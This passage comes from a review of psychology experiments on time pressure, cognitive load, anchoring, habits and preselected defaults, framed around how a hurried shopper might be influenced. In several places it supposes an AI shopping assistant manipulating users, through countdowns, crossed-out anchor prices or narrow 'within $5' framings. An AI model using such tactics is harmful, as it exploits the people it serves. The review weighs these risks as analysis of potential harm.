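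Sprenger and colleagues counted recalled dishes directly only in a third experiment, in which 101 students heard the tones while learning the orders. The students later listed the dishes they remembered and made their judgments with full attention. Those who had learned under heavier load recalled fewer dishes and gave judgments with higher sums. In general, students who recalled fewer dishes gave higher sums (the correlations were −0.33 and −0.47 for two kinds of menu), and load had no remaining effect once the researchers took recall into account. This is good evidence that the number of alternatives matters. But the distraction ended before the students made their judgments, so the experiment tested the effect of poorer memories rather than reduced attention during judgment. The result also contradicted the HyGene model, which had predicted lower sums under heavier load because it assumes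 that good learning strengthens memory for the dish being judged even more than for the alternatives.

The Bayesian sampler can explain high sums without missing alternatives, because its pull towards 50% raises all eight estimates. If the strength of the prior, b, is set to 1, sums of 262% and 272% correspond to about 1.7 and 1.5 samples per judgment. If that model is right, people drew about a fifth of a sample less per judgment when holding eight letters in memory.

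### Causal reasoning under a deadline

In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) tested the same people under different deadlines, which allows a cleaner comparison than Dasgupta and colleagues' use of separate groups. Participants studied three small causal systems, such as one in which low interest rates and high trade deficits each cause low retirement savings. They learned how strong the causes were from 32 cases. They then answered 27 questions about each system three times, with deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds. Kolvoort and colleagues examined overall accuracy and three well-known errors.

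The first is a Markov violation, which means treating information as relevant when something already known makes it irrelevant. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen, 2023) gives an example in which an accident causes a traffic jam, and the jam makes someone late for work. Once you know there is a jam, whether an accident caused it doesn't change the chance of being late. In the proportions used in the 2024 experiments, 12 of the 32 days would have both an accident and a jam, and the person would be late on 9 of them. Another 4 days would have a jam without an accident, and the person would be late on 3. The chance of being late is 75% in both cases, yet people tend to judge it higher when they hear there was an accident.

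The second error is a failure to explain away. Suppose a friend has a headache, and the only possible causes are flu and last night's drinking. In the proportions that participants saw, 14 people with headaches would include 6 with both causes, 4 with only flu and 4 who only drank. The probability of flu is therefore 10 in 14, or 71%. It rises to 100% if you learn that your friend did not drink, and falls to 60% if you learn that he did. Participants hardly made these adjustments. When they learned that the other cause was absent, participants in the first experiment should have raised their estimates by 29 percentage points but raised them by less than one. When they learned that it was present, they should have lowered their estimates by 11 points but raised them by about 5. The third error is conservatism, the pull towards 50%.

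Davis and Rehder's Mutation Sampler, a leading sampling model, attributes all three errors to taking too few samples. In this model, people use an MCMC chain to sample possible states of the causal system. The chain starts with everything present or everything absent, and each step may change one variable. A short chain therefore includes too many states in which accident, jam and lateness occur together.

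To see the size of this error in the traffic example, suppose many people run such a chain, half of them starting with all three events and half with none. After one step, among the chains with a jam, the person is late in 87% of those with an accident and 75% of those without. After three steps, the 87% has fallen to 77%, close to the correct 75%. People in a hurry should therefore commit larger Markov violations, and for a similar reason they should be worse at explaining away.

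Kolvoort and colleagues instead found that Markov violations and failures to explain away were about as large under every deadline. The average error of an answer did rise, from 12.6 percentage points with a 20-second deadline to 14.5 with a 6-second deadline, so the deadline affected people's reasoning. A nonsignificant result could mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with and without an effect. These favoured no effect of the deadline on explaining away by 11 to 1. For Markov violations, they favoured no effect by more than 100 to 1 in two of the causal systems, analysed together, and by about 6 to 1 in the third. A second experiment, run online, gave similar results.

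Conservatism seemed to depend on time, but the effect of the deadline itself was unclear. In the first experiment, answers were 6.4 points too close to 50% with a 6-second deadline and about 5 points too close with 9 or 20 seconds. This difference was significant in a standard test, but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by about 9 to 1. In the second experiment, the deadline had no significant effect on conservatism. More consistently, people gave more conservative answers the longer they took, especially as a short deadline approached. Kolvoort and colleagues interpret this as pressure building as time runs out.

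This result can still fit the sampling view, in which more time should mean more samples and less conservatism, because the slow answers may have been to harder questions. In the model by Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, people keep sampling until one option is far enough ahead, so they take longest when their samples disagree. Consistent with this, slow answers in the second experiment were less accurate than fast ones when participants had little confidence, but more accurate when they were confident.

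The Mutation Sampler predicts more conservatism under time pressure for a different reason. When a short chain has visited none of the states that a question is about, the model's estimate is 50%. Shorter deadlines should therefore produce more answers of exactly 50%. About 5% of answers were exactly 50%, but this share did not change detectably with the deadline.

Kolvoort and colleagues propose instead that people combine what they work out from a question with prior expectations about what a good answer looks like. When they have worked out little, because the question is confusing or the time is short, they rely mostly on those expectations and their answers move towards 50%. This resembles the Bayesian sampler's account of conservatism, and it fits the finding that people gave their most conservative answers when they were least confident. Kolvoort and colleagues consider a different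 explanation for the other two errors, which is that people may just count how many of the known facts point towards an event. Counting is so quick and automatic that a deadline of several seconds makes no difference.

A defender of sampling could reply that two effects of a shorter chain cancel each other out. Suppose that a person's chain makes lateness look 6 points more likely after an accident when she draws ten samples, and 10 points more likely when she draws two. If she also adjusts her estimates with a prior whose strength b is 1, the adjustment shrinks the first gap to 10/12 of its size and the second to half, so both become 5 points. It would be a coincidence, though, if the two effects balanced this well in different causal systems and at every deadline. The reply would be convincing only if someone fitted such a model to the data and showed that it does better than a model that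 simply counts samples.

A more serious weakness is that Kolvoort and colleagues excluded many participants. They had decided in advance to leave out anyone whose answers were off by more than 18 percentage points on average, the error of someone who answers 50% to every question. This removed 15 of 41 participants in the first experiment and 20 of 37 in the second, leaving 26 and 17. Kolvoort and colleagues point out that comparable studies have lost between 29% and 44% of their participants, and they concluded from a separate analysis that the excluded people had not understood or followed the instructions. But the criterion counted all of a person's answers, including the hurried ones, so it may also have removed people whose reasoning got much worse under a deadline. The findings hold for people who can do the task reasonably well even when hurried, whom time pressure may affect least.

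### From less time to fewer samples

In all of these experiments, researchers shorten the time or add a task and then infer that people drew fewer samples. This inference relies on an assumption common to recent sampling models. In the framework in *Noise in Cognition*, for instance, the number of samples determines how long a response takes. If this is right, someone who answers sooner has usually drawn fewer samples. But a time limit need not make anyone answer sooner. A discussion of urgency in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a warning by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello that a time constraint does not necessarily create time pressure. Pressure arises when people feel that they have too little time, which depends on how much they think they need.

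By this standard, the deadlines in the causal experiments were fairly mild. Participants missed only 19 deadlines in the entire first experiment, although each person answered 243 questions. Still, the shorter deadlines made people answer faster and less accurately, so we can't dismiss the stable Markov violations by saying that nobody felt hurried. A two-second deadline might have a different effect, but participants would barely have time to read the question.

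Researchers can directly observe people taking fewer samples when the samples are information they look up. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, a preregistered study, people played two games about dividing money and could look up information before each decision. Under high time pressure, they answered in about 1.1 seconds instead of 2.2, and their lookups per decision fell from 2.17 to 1.39 in one game and from 2.21 to 1.66 in the other. Time pressure may reduce mental samples in the same way, but looking up less information also changes the evidence people have.

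The prediction that has held up best is that mentioning improbable members of a category in a question lowers people's estimates. *The samplr package*, which introduces software for simulating sampling models, lists this among the patterns that such models reproduce. However, the prediction concerns where a chain of samples starts, and people show the effect even with 20 seconds to answer. The predictions about a smaller sampling budget have held up less well. In both experiments that divided people's attention while they judged, their judgments had higher sums, as HyGene and the Bayesian sampler predict, but the increase was small. Hurried people made larger errors overall, which almost any theory of reasoning would predict. The evidence is inconsistent on whether hurry increases conservatism, subadditivity and superadditivity, and the Mutation Sampler's prediction of larger Markov violations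 and worse explaining away failed in two experiments. Because people make these two causal errors just as readily with 20 seconds to think, an observer who saw a user make one could not conclude that an assistant had hurried her.

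## Experiments on anchoring when time or attention is short

In the MCMC model, a person who runs out of time stays near her anchor, so whoever sets the anchor can steer her by rushing her. Early experiments seemed to support this prediction, but larger ones have since failed to find the effect. Some psychologists now doubt that people adjust from anchors the way the older theory describes.

### Stopping at a plausible value

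Someone who has to guess the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water. She knows this is too high, so she knows to adjust downward. Psychologists call her starting point a self-generated anchor, in contrast to a provided anchor such as a crossed-out price. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) reports that people adjust too little from self-generated anchors because they stop at the first plausible value, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. People under cognitive load are less able to do so, and in the experiments they stayed closer to their anchors.

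Suppose the guesser finds anything between −15°C and −35°C plausible. If she adjusts down from 0°C, she stops at −15°C when distracted but might go on to −25°C with her full attention. On this account, distraction does limited damage, because even a distracted person keeps adjusting until her answer seems plausible. An MCMC chain that stops after one or two steps could instead leave her with an answer she would reject if she checked it.

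Lieder and colleagues fitted their 2012 model to these results. The fitted cost of a step, relative to the cost of error, was 0.31 under load and 0.18 without it. In the model, the remaining bias is proportional to the cost of a step, so load should leave about 1.7 times as much bias. Because the researchers chose the costs to match the data, the fit shows that the model can describe the effect of load, but not that load raises the cost of a step.

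### A price on every second

A later experiment set the costs in advance. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people online to predict when a commuter would get on a bus. Participants saw the timetable, ten earlier departures and the time at which the commuter reached the stop, then clicked on a timeline. Sometimes the commuter had missed the first bus and had to take the second, which in the paper's example was due 20 minutes later. Each prediction earned

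points = max(0, 100 − cₑ · error − cₜ · seconds).

Participants lost either zero or 10 points per unit of error (cₑ) and either zero or 30 points per second (cₜ). Each participant made 20 predictions under each of the four combinations. There was no deadline, but at 30 points per second, participants could earn nothing from a prediction after 3.3 seconds. In the first experiment 100 points were worth one cent, so at that rate each second cost only about a third of a cent.

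The researchers recruited 30 people and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. They gave participants no anchor, but inferred one from how closely each person's predictions followed the actual departure times. Relative adjustment is 100% if predictions rise by a minute for every minute that the bus leaves later, and 0% if they stay the same regardless of when it leaves. On average, participants seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and adjust 41% of the way to the correct value. Relative adjustment fell from 50.7% to 31.0% when taking longer was penalized, and rose from 31.6% to 50.1% when errors were penalized.

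The second experiment provided anchors by asking participants, before each prediction, whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time. That time was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. The researchers recruited 60 people and kept 43 after exclusions. Penalizing time reduced relative adjustment from 37.2% to 28.2%. Penalizing error increased it, but the reported figures conflict. The rise is from 31.2% to 34.2% in the paper's text, but from 27.3% to 38.2% when calculated from the averages for the four conditions.

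| What cost points | Relative adjustment, no anchor provided | Relative adjustment, anchor provided |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time and errors | 42.5% | 32.0% |

When participants lost points only for taking time, the best strategy was to click anywhere at once, so low adjustment was expected in that condition. The two conditions that penalized errors make a better comparison, because a shopper loses money if she misjudges a price. Between those two, adjustment was also lower when time was penalized, by about 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. As Lieder and colleagues acknowledge, testing only two levels of each penalty cannot show whether people adjust gradually less as the time penalty rises or just switch from a slow way of estimating to a fast one.

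### What the percentages measure

These results are less direct evidence about anchoring than they seem. The computer drew each departure time at random, so participants could not have known it. If the commuter arrived early, the best prediction was the same whether the bus then left on time or eight minutes late. So even a perfect reasoner would have scored below 100%, and the percentages don't measure how far people fell short of what their evidence supported. The differences between conditions are more informative, because the researchers assigned the bus delays independently of the prices.

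But relative adjustment can also fall for reasons unrelated to anchors. Suppose a hurried participant thinks as carefully as ever on six trials out of ten and clicks on the same familiar spot by default on the other four. Her relative adjustment falls by 40%, almost exactly the proportional drop in the first experiment, even though her answers on the six careful trials are no closer to an anchor than before.

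Anchors supplied by the experimenter allow a better test of whether hurry keeps people near an anchor. If it does, penalizing time should widen the gap between predictions made after a high anchor and those made after a low one. The paper's main tests measure relative adjustment, not this gap. Across all conditions, participants predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 minutes after a low one. In the paper's example timetable, the two anchors were 20 minutes apart. If people had started from them and moved less than 30% of the way to the correct value, their predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes, not two.

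The fitted model has the same problem. It places the starting points at 9.74 and 12.69 minutes, whereas the anchors in the example timetable correspond to delays of 3 and 23 minutes. People seem to have started mostly from their own expectation, which the provided number shifted slightly. The experiments are good evidence that people make less use of what they know when every second costs them something, but much weaker evidence that hurrying makes people more influenced by a number someone else has chosen.

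### Replications with cognitive load

Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, report three replications of experiments by Epley and Gilovich, with 657 participants in total (the preprint, *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (2022), gives 653). They looked at cognitive load, warning people about the bias beforehand, and how much people enjoy thinking. Anchoring was robust, but they found no evidence that any of these factors changed its strength, whether people generated the anchor themselves or the experimenter provided it.

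The result for self-generated anchors matters most because load was expected to have its clearest effect there. Someone estimating vodka's freezing point from 0°C knows the answer is lower, so if load makes her adjust less, her estimate should be too high. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the 2024 paper's outcome as mixed. It also lists an earlier attempt to replicate the effect of forewarning as a failure.

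Another experiment tried to reduce people's willingness to think rather than their ability to. It used ego depletion, a state in which people supposedly prefer to avoid mental effort. *Does ego depletion reduce judgment adjustment for both internally and externally generated anchors?* describes this large, preregistered test, in which the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Depletion did not affect anchoring, whether the anchors were internally or externally generated.

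Despite these results, load may still have an effect. A replication can miss a small effect, and people can keep up their performance on one task by neglecting the other, as some of Sprenger and colleagues' participants may have done when they had to remember eight letters. But Epley and Gilovich's finding is no longer a secure basis for estimating how much a distracting assistant would increase anchoring.

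### Four experiments with deadlines

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments on time pressure that gave conflicting results. Yik and colleagues found stronger anchoring under time pressure when people judged the feelings of characters in stories, while Zong and Guo found no difference when consumers judged prices. Neither experiment was preregistered. Röseler and colleagues then ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total.

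| Task | People | Time allowed | Did estimates move towards the anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths, typed | 180 | 120 seconds for 30 questions, or no limit | Yes |
| Flight distances, marked on a scale | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question | No, they moved away |
| Number of letters in a display, two options | 60 | 1 second per answer, or no limit | No |
| General knowledge, typed | 368 | 7 seconds per question, or no limit | Yes |

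Having less time did not significantly increase anchoring in any of the four studies, but they differ a good deal in what we can learn from them.

In the river study, each question came with a hint that the river was longer or shorter than a given figure, which was either half or twice its true length. The researchers analyzed only the first six questions, because even slow participants would have reached those. Anchoring was very strong. Without a time limit, estimates averaged 1,507 km higher after high anchors than after low ones. With the limit, the gap was 1,629 km. The difference between the two gaps was well within chance.

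But the limit may not have made people think less about each river. Most participants with the limit answered 12 to 17 questions in about two minutes, or 7 to 10 seconds per question. Those without it answered all 30 in a median of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per question. The limited group reported feeling much more time pressure but did not report hurrying more than the other group. They may have run out of time before reaching the later questions.

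The general-knowledge study is more convincing. Participants saw another person's supposed answer and then estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat. The 7-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds. Anchoring was again strong, and the limit had no detectable effect on it. However, the researchers excluded 52 people who had missed the limit on at least one question, which weakens the result because these may have been the people who most needed the time.

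### The two tasks in which anchoring vanished

Röseler and colleagues had participants estimate flight distances by clicking on a scale from 0 to 1,300 km, because people can't type a four-digit number in four seconds. Participants could use the time to think but could click only in the last two seconds. Their estimates went past the correct value, away from the anchor. For two pairs of cities that were each 503 km apart, for example, participants estimated about 657 km on average after a low anchor and 488 km after a high one.

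Röseler and colleagues suggest that a nearby anchor may repel estimates, as in the dot-counting experiment that Zhu and colleagues discuss. The scale may also have contributed. When the correct answer was 503 km, the anchors were about 300 and 700 km, and hints told people whether the answer was above or below the anchor. "More than 300" left a range of 300 to 1,300 km, with a midpoint of 800, while "less than 700" left a range of 0 to 700 km, with a midpoint of 350. Anyone who leaned towards the middle of the remaining range would therefore give a higher answer after the lower anchor. Whichever explanation is right, people's answers were about as far from the anchor after 4 seconds as after 22.

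For the other new task, participants looked for two seconds at a jumble of the letters b and d, then chose between two possible counts of the letter b. One option was correct, and on trials with a hint, the other was closer to the hint. Neither hints nor a one-second limit significantly increased errors. The combination of hints and the time limit came closest to the predicted pattern. According to the fitted model, a typical participant under time pressure was right 64% of the time without a hint and 55% with one, compared with 59% and 57% without time pressure. This pattern could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had recruited only 60 of the 100 people they had planned for, so the result justifies repeating the experiment but not believing in the effect.

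We can't learn much from either task about whether hurry strengthens anchoring, because neither produced ordinary anchoring in the first place. That leaves the river and general-knowledge studies, which had 548 participants in total.

### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

Neither study could reliably have detected a small increase in anchoring. The river study had a 95% chance of detecting an increase of about 44% (0.49 standard deviations), and the general-knowledge study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of roughly 50%.

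The bus experiments suggest how large an effect to expect. Taken at face value, putting a price on time in the second experiment raised the share of the distance that people failed to cover from 62.8% to 71.8%, which made anchoring about 14% stronger. The first experiment implies an increase of about 40%, but it provided no anchors, whereas all four of Röseler and colleagues' studies did. An increase of 14% would have been very hard to detect in any one of their studies.

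Röseler and colleagues also pooled all four studies and found an average correlation between time pressure and anchoring of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. A 14% increase would correspond to a correlation of about 0.08 in the river study and 0.04 in the general-knowledge study, both inside that interval. The new results are therefore evidence against a large effect of time pressure when anchors are provided, but they are compatible with either no effect or the modest one in the second bus experiment.

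### Why the experiments disagree

The results may differ because Lieder and colleagues charged for every second, while Röseler and colleagues set time limits. A charge rewards people for stopping early, but a limit lets them think until time runs out, and they may respond by thinking faster. If so, a shopping assistant whose discount shrinks by a dollar every ten seconds would distort estimates more than one whose offer expires after two minutes. Röseler and colleagues also paid nothing for accuracy, so their participants may not have tried hard even with unlimited time. The lack of payment cannot be the whole explanation, because in the bus experiments charging for time reduced adjustment even when errors carried no penalty.

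The tasks also differed in how much people knew beforehand. In the bus experiments, people had just studied ten departures and practised with feedback. Few people know much about the length of the Murrumbidgee, one of the rivers in the 2025 study, and more time cannot help someone who has no relevant knowledge. If this is why the results differ, hurry does most harm to a user who has useful information but has not yet used it, such as a shopper who has just read twenty blender reviews. A shopper who knows nothing about blenders would stay close to the crossed-out price even with plenty of time.

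Chance may also explain part of the result. After exclusions, the two bus experiments had 24 and 43 participants, and small experiments that find an effect often overestimate it. The reduction in adjustment was about half as large in the second experiment as in the first. Still, each person made 80 predictions under all four conditions, and both experiments found the effect, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A small true effect would hardly matter to one shopper, but a company whose assistant talks to millions might still find it worth exploiting.

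Then there is the possibility that people had finished adjusting before the deadline. Röseler and colleagues write the older theory as a formula in which a person takes a fixed number of equal steps with a pause after each:

adjustment after t seconds = strength · min(⌊t / pause⌋, number).

Strength is the size of a step, and the brackets round down to whole steps. Someone who takes four steps at half-second intervals finishes in two seconds, so a 7-second limit doesn't affect her. If adjustment is that quick, a countdown is harmless unless it is very short, and how short depends on the decision. Two minutes is enough to guess a cat's speed but perhaps not to compare three blenders. To judge whether a countdown is harmful, an observer would need to know both its length and how long unhurried users take.

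Defenders of the formula can explain away almost any negative result by assuming that the steps are fast enough. Röseler and colleagues reject that defence, partly because people in other experiments could report their individual adjustments, which would be hard if the whole process took a fraction of a second. They conclude that the current theory is wrong and suggest that people may adjust back and forth instead of in one direction. Load might then change how many steps a person takes without changing her final estimate. This doesn't save the MCMC model, whose steps can already go either way, because it still predicts that the average estimate moves away from the anchor as people take more steps.

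Some explanations for missing effects still assume that people adjust from the anchor. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) argues that people adjust from provided anchors too, but that this is hard to detect when they are unsure which direction to adjust. If some shoppers think $120 is too high for a blender and others think it is too low, extra thought moves their estimates in opposite directions and the average may barely change. This might explain the general-knowledge study, but not the other three, in which the hints indicated which way to adjust.

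Time has no obvious role in another theory of anchoring. According to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), people may avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the answer was within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance. An AI assistant could exploit this without a countdown timer by asking whether a fair price might be within $5 of the crossed-out one.

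If time plays no part in anchoring, a crossed-out price misleads a shopper with a free afternoon as much as one with two minutes. Protecting the hurried shopper from it would then mean removing the price rather than the countdown. The general-knowledge study gives some support to this view, since its participants answered more than twice as fast with no detectable increase in anchoring. An experiment could settle more of the dispute by teaching people the relevant facts, paying them for accuracy, and randomly assigning them to a charge for the time they take, a deadline or neither. It would test whether the gap between estimates after high and low anchors widens when people are hurried.

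## Whether hurried and distracted people fall back on defaults

Hurry might also make people fall back on a default instead of an anchored estimate. For someone shopping for a blender, the default might be her habit of accepting the store's offers, an option the website has already ticked, or her prior belief that most cheap blenders last. These defaults can lead to different choices, so we can predict what hurried people will do only if we know which one they use.

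### Habits

It takes effort to match one's actions to the situation, because one has to recognise the situation and remember what to do in it. Policy compression is a theory of how people save some of this effort. A policy is a rule that gives the chance of each action in each situation. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the action depends on the situation. If two situations are equally common and a person always acts differently in them, it is one bit. If she always does the same thing, it is zero. According to the theory, the best policy maximises

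expected reward − c · I(S; A),

where I(S; A) is the mutual information between situation and action, and c is the price of a bit, meaning the reward a person would give up to save herself one bit. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the solution, which in this notation is

P(a | s) ∝ P(a) · 2^(Q(s, a) / c).

P(a) is how often she takes action a overall, and Q(s, a) is the reward she can expect from it in situation s. When each bit of information takes little effort to process, she chooses based on the expected reward. As the effort per bit increases, the second factor approaches 1 for every action, so her choices shift toward what she usually does.

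Suppose 80% of a store's offers are good, and a customer gains a dollar each time she accepts a good offer or declines a bad one. If she always accepts, she gains an average of 80 cents per offer and uses no bits of information. If she told good offers from bad perfectly, she would gain another 20 cents per offer but use an average of 0.72 bits on each.

| Price of a bit | Good offers she accepts | Bad offers she accepts | Average gain per offer, before mental costs |
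|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | $1.00 |
| 25 cents | 99% | 25% | $0.94 |
| 33 cents | 98% | 49% | $0.89 |
| 50 cents or more | 100% | 100% | $0.80 |

Nearly all her mistakes come from accepting the rarer bad offers, so a store with mostly good offers could slip in a few bad ones while its customers are in a hurry. If 80 in 100 offers were bad, her habit would be to decline, and the store would lose sales of its few good offers when she hurried.

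In the theory, hurry matters because using more bits takes longer. Liu and colleagues assume that people try to earn as much as possible per second, counting the gap between decisions as part of the time. Suppose a careful response takes one second and earns 75 cents on average, while a careless one takes half a second and earns 50. Without a gap, careless responses earn more per second (100 cents instead of 75). With a two-second gap, careful responses earn more per second (25 cents instead of 20).

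To test this, the researchers had 97 people learn which of four keys went with each of four images. The right key earned a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. As predicted, people's key presses depended less on the image when the next image came immediately than when it came after two seconds. In three further experiments, with 99, 153 and 119 people, actions depended more on the image when there were more images to tell apart or more money at stake. So people don't seem to be limited to a fixed number of bits. They also used fewer bits than would have earned them the most, and Liu and colleagues infer that using bits takes mental effort as well as time.

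But these results don't show that people fell back on a habit, because the four images were equally common and each had its own key, so no key was a good choice overall. In this design, paying less attention to the image looks the same as making more mistakes. The short gap made time more valuable without setting a deadline, much like the charge per second in the bus experiments.

*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence of repetition. In each of 40 rounds, 99 people chose 20 times among four options, learning from experience how well each one paid. In some rounds they had only 400 milliseconds per choice and earned nothing if they were late. The time limit raised the odds that they would repeat their previous choice by about 40%, and whether they repeated it depended less on how well it had just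 paid.

The time limit also reduced exploration, which means trying an uncertain option partly to learn about it. In rounds where all four options paid the same on average, people's odds of choosing the one with the most variable payoffs were 44% higher with unlimited time. Wu and colleagues found that people took longer to choose uncertain options, which may be why they chose them less often when time was short. A hurried shopper might stay with a brand she knows for the same reason.

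However, 400 milliseconds is barely enough time to press a key, and pressing the same key again requires no new movement, so some of the repetition may reflect how people move rather than how they judge. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people with less time or attention chose less consistently or were more willing to pick uncertain options.

### Preselected options

White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested directly whether time pressure makes people stick with a preselected option. In two of their experiments, people imagined they could donate a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. The researchers randomly gave each person a form with either "donate" or "don't donate" preselected, and either two seconds to choose or no time limit.

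| Participants | Time allowed | Donated with "donate" preselected | Donated with "don't donate" preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 2 seconds | 73% | 31% |
| 119 | No limit | 50% | 57% |
| 222 | 2 seconds | 86% | 32% |
| 222 | No limit | 74% | 57% |

Preselecting an option shifted choices by 42 and 54 percentage points in the hurried groups but had no significant effect in the others. In an earlier experiment with real donations and no time limit, preselection had no overall effect, but people who decided within about 1.6 seconds tended to follow it and those who took longer than 3.9 seconds tended to go against it.

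These figures fit a simple model, like the earlier one for ticked boxes, in which some hurried people make no choice and the rest choose as they would have without a time limit. Under this model, 42% of hurried people made no choice in the smaller experiment and 54% in the larger one, and the rest donated 53% and 70% of the time. People without a time limit donated at similar average rates, 54% and 66%. If the model is right, the limit stopped about half of the hurried participants from choosing and hardly affected the rest.

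People who kept the default may have run out of time to switch, as White and colleagues recognise. In the larger experiment, people with the two-second limit took 2.0 seconds on average, with little variation. White and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 637 people that separated the time limit from people's knowledge of it. They report that short decision times strengthened the effect of preselection even when people were unaware of the limit, so people needn't feel rushed for it to happen. Whether someone donated by default because she thought too little or because she clicked too late makes little difference to her, but only the first explanation would support the idea that hurry reduces the number of samples.

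Experiments that allowed more time have not found that hurried people rely more on defaults. White and colleagues describe one by Dinner and colleagues, in which people choosing light bulbs relied on the preselected option about equally whether they took roughly 20 seconds or a minute. In another, by Steffel and colleagues, recommending that people take at least a minute to choose hotel amenities made no difference, but they took about five minutes with or without the recommendation. White and colleagues argue that the decisions in both experiments were too long. In an experiment Gärtner reported in 2018, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and time pressure did not make them more likely to follow a default.

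Cognitive load has not increased reliance on preselected options either. In the first experiment of *Do nudges make use of automatic processing* (2020), 840 people imagined renting a new apartment and chose from 14 environmentally friendly amenities, each adding a few pounds to the monthly rent. Meanwhile, they had to remember either four dots in a straight line or five scattered ones. They ended up with an average of 11.8 amenities if all 14 were preselected and 5.6 if none were, and this difference was practically the same under both loads. Among people who started with everything preselected, a further test ruled out an effect of load larger than about three-quarters of an amenity. But there was no time limit, so people with the harder pattern could have made up for the distraction by taking longer.

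In the second experiment, the researchers asked half of 372 people to think carefully and give at least three reasons for their choices. If preselection works because people think too little, this should have weakened its effect. Those who had to give reasons chose about one amenity fewer than the others, but preselection did not have a significantly smaller effect on them.

People may accept a preselected option because they interpret it as advice from someone who knows more, which even a perfect reasoner would treat as evidence. They may also feel that unticking a box means giving up something they already have. People can react in either way without being hurried or distracted, so a customer's acceptance of a preselected option doesn't show that she failed to think about it.

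A preselected option can also help a distracted person. In *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Default Nudges on Decision‐Making* (Erfanian, Meunier and Gajewski, 2026), people did an auditing task while remembering a pattern of dots. Load alone only slowed their responses. Preselecting an answer made them faster, and under load it also made them more accurate when the preselected answer was the most probable one and less accurate when it wasn't. So whether a default helps a distracted user depends on who chose it and why.

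### Prior beliefs

A person without time to consider new evidence might rely on what she believed before. Our shopper buys the blender 30% of the time if she draws one sample from her posterior. If she hasn't taken in the complaint about the burning smell, she draws the sample from her prior instead and buys the blender 60% of the time. A seller would benefit from hurrying a customer who has just read something worse than she expected, but not one who has just read something better.

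The bus experiments come closest to testing this prediction, but they cannot distinguish a return to prior expectations from clicking on a familiar spot.

A better test would give people a prior far from the middle of the scale. Suppose they learn that 90% of blenders last and then read the complaint, which lowers the correct answer to 72%. If hurried people fall back on their prior, their answers should rise towards 90%. If they are drawn to the middle of the scale, as in conservatism, their answers should fall towards 50%. Until someone runs such an experiment, the idea that hurried people return to their prior beliefs is mostly a prediction.

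### Simple rules that hurry can disrupt

Hurried people may also keep using the evidence but apply a simpler rule to it. Suppose a shopper compares two blenders on seven features and cares most about the warranty. With a rule called take-the-best, she picks the blender with the better warranty and looks at the next most important feature only if the warranties are equally good. With tallying, she picks the blender that is better on more features, however minor they are.

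Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that whether take-the-best works better than tallying under time pressure depends on how the information is displayed, even though take-the-best uses less of it. They taught people one of the two rules and had them use it to predict which of two countries would have the higher economic output, based on seven statistics. In the first experiment, with 206 people, coloured ticks and crosses showed which country did better on each statistic, and the order of the statistics changed every time. A two-second limit made people much worse at following take-the-best but hardly affected tallying. People can see at a glance which column has more ticks, but they have to search for the most important row.

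In the second experiment, with 194 people, the most important statistic always came first, and words such as "better" and "worse" replaced the coloured symbols. This time the time limit mainly harmed tallying. Because participants had to use the rule they had learned, the experiments show which rule is harder to use in a hurry, not which one people would choose. Even so, the layout of a comparison table might affect what a hurried shopper can consider. If the table shows coloured ticks in no particular order, a seller could gain by adding several trivial features.

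When people choose their own strategy, they may simplify sensibly, using less evidence without falling back on a default. In the dissertation *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Satisficing Decision Making*, Oh (2017) had people predict which of two options would win, using several cues that differed in how informative they were. Under pressure, people tended to ignore the least informative cues and keep using the best ones.

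### Biases that take time to develop

Hurry can even remove a bias. Say a shop sells a $60 blender with a one-year warranty and a $100 blender with a five-year warranty, then adds a $120 blender that also has a five-year warranty. Nobody should want the new one, because the $100 blender has the same warranty and is cheaper. Yet adding it tends to make people choose the $100 blender over the $60 one, which psychologists call the attraction effect. If the $120 blender has a seven-year warranty instead, it is a reasonable choice, and the $100 blender becomes the middle option. People then tend to favour the $100 blender as a compromise, which is called the compromise effect.

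Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, showed 164 students sets of three products for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds, then removed the information and asked them to choose immediately. The attraction (asymmetric dominance) and compromise effects generally grew with viewing time. The attraction effect became significant at four seconds and the compromise effect at six. An earlier experiment by Dhar and colleagues also found a smaller compromise effect with a 15-second limit than with unlimited time.

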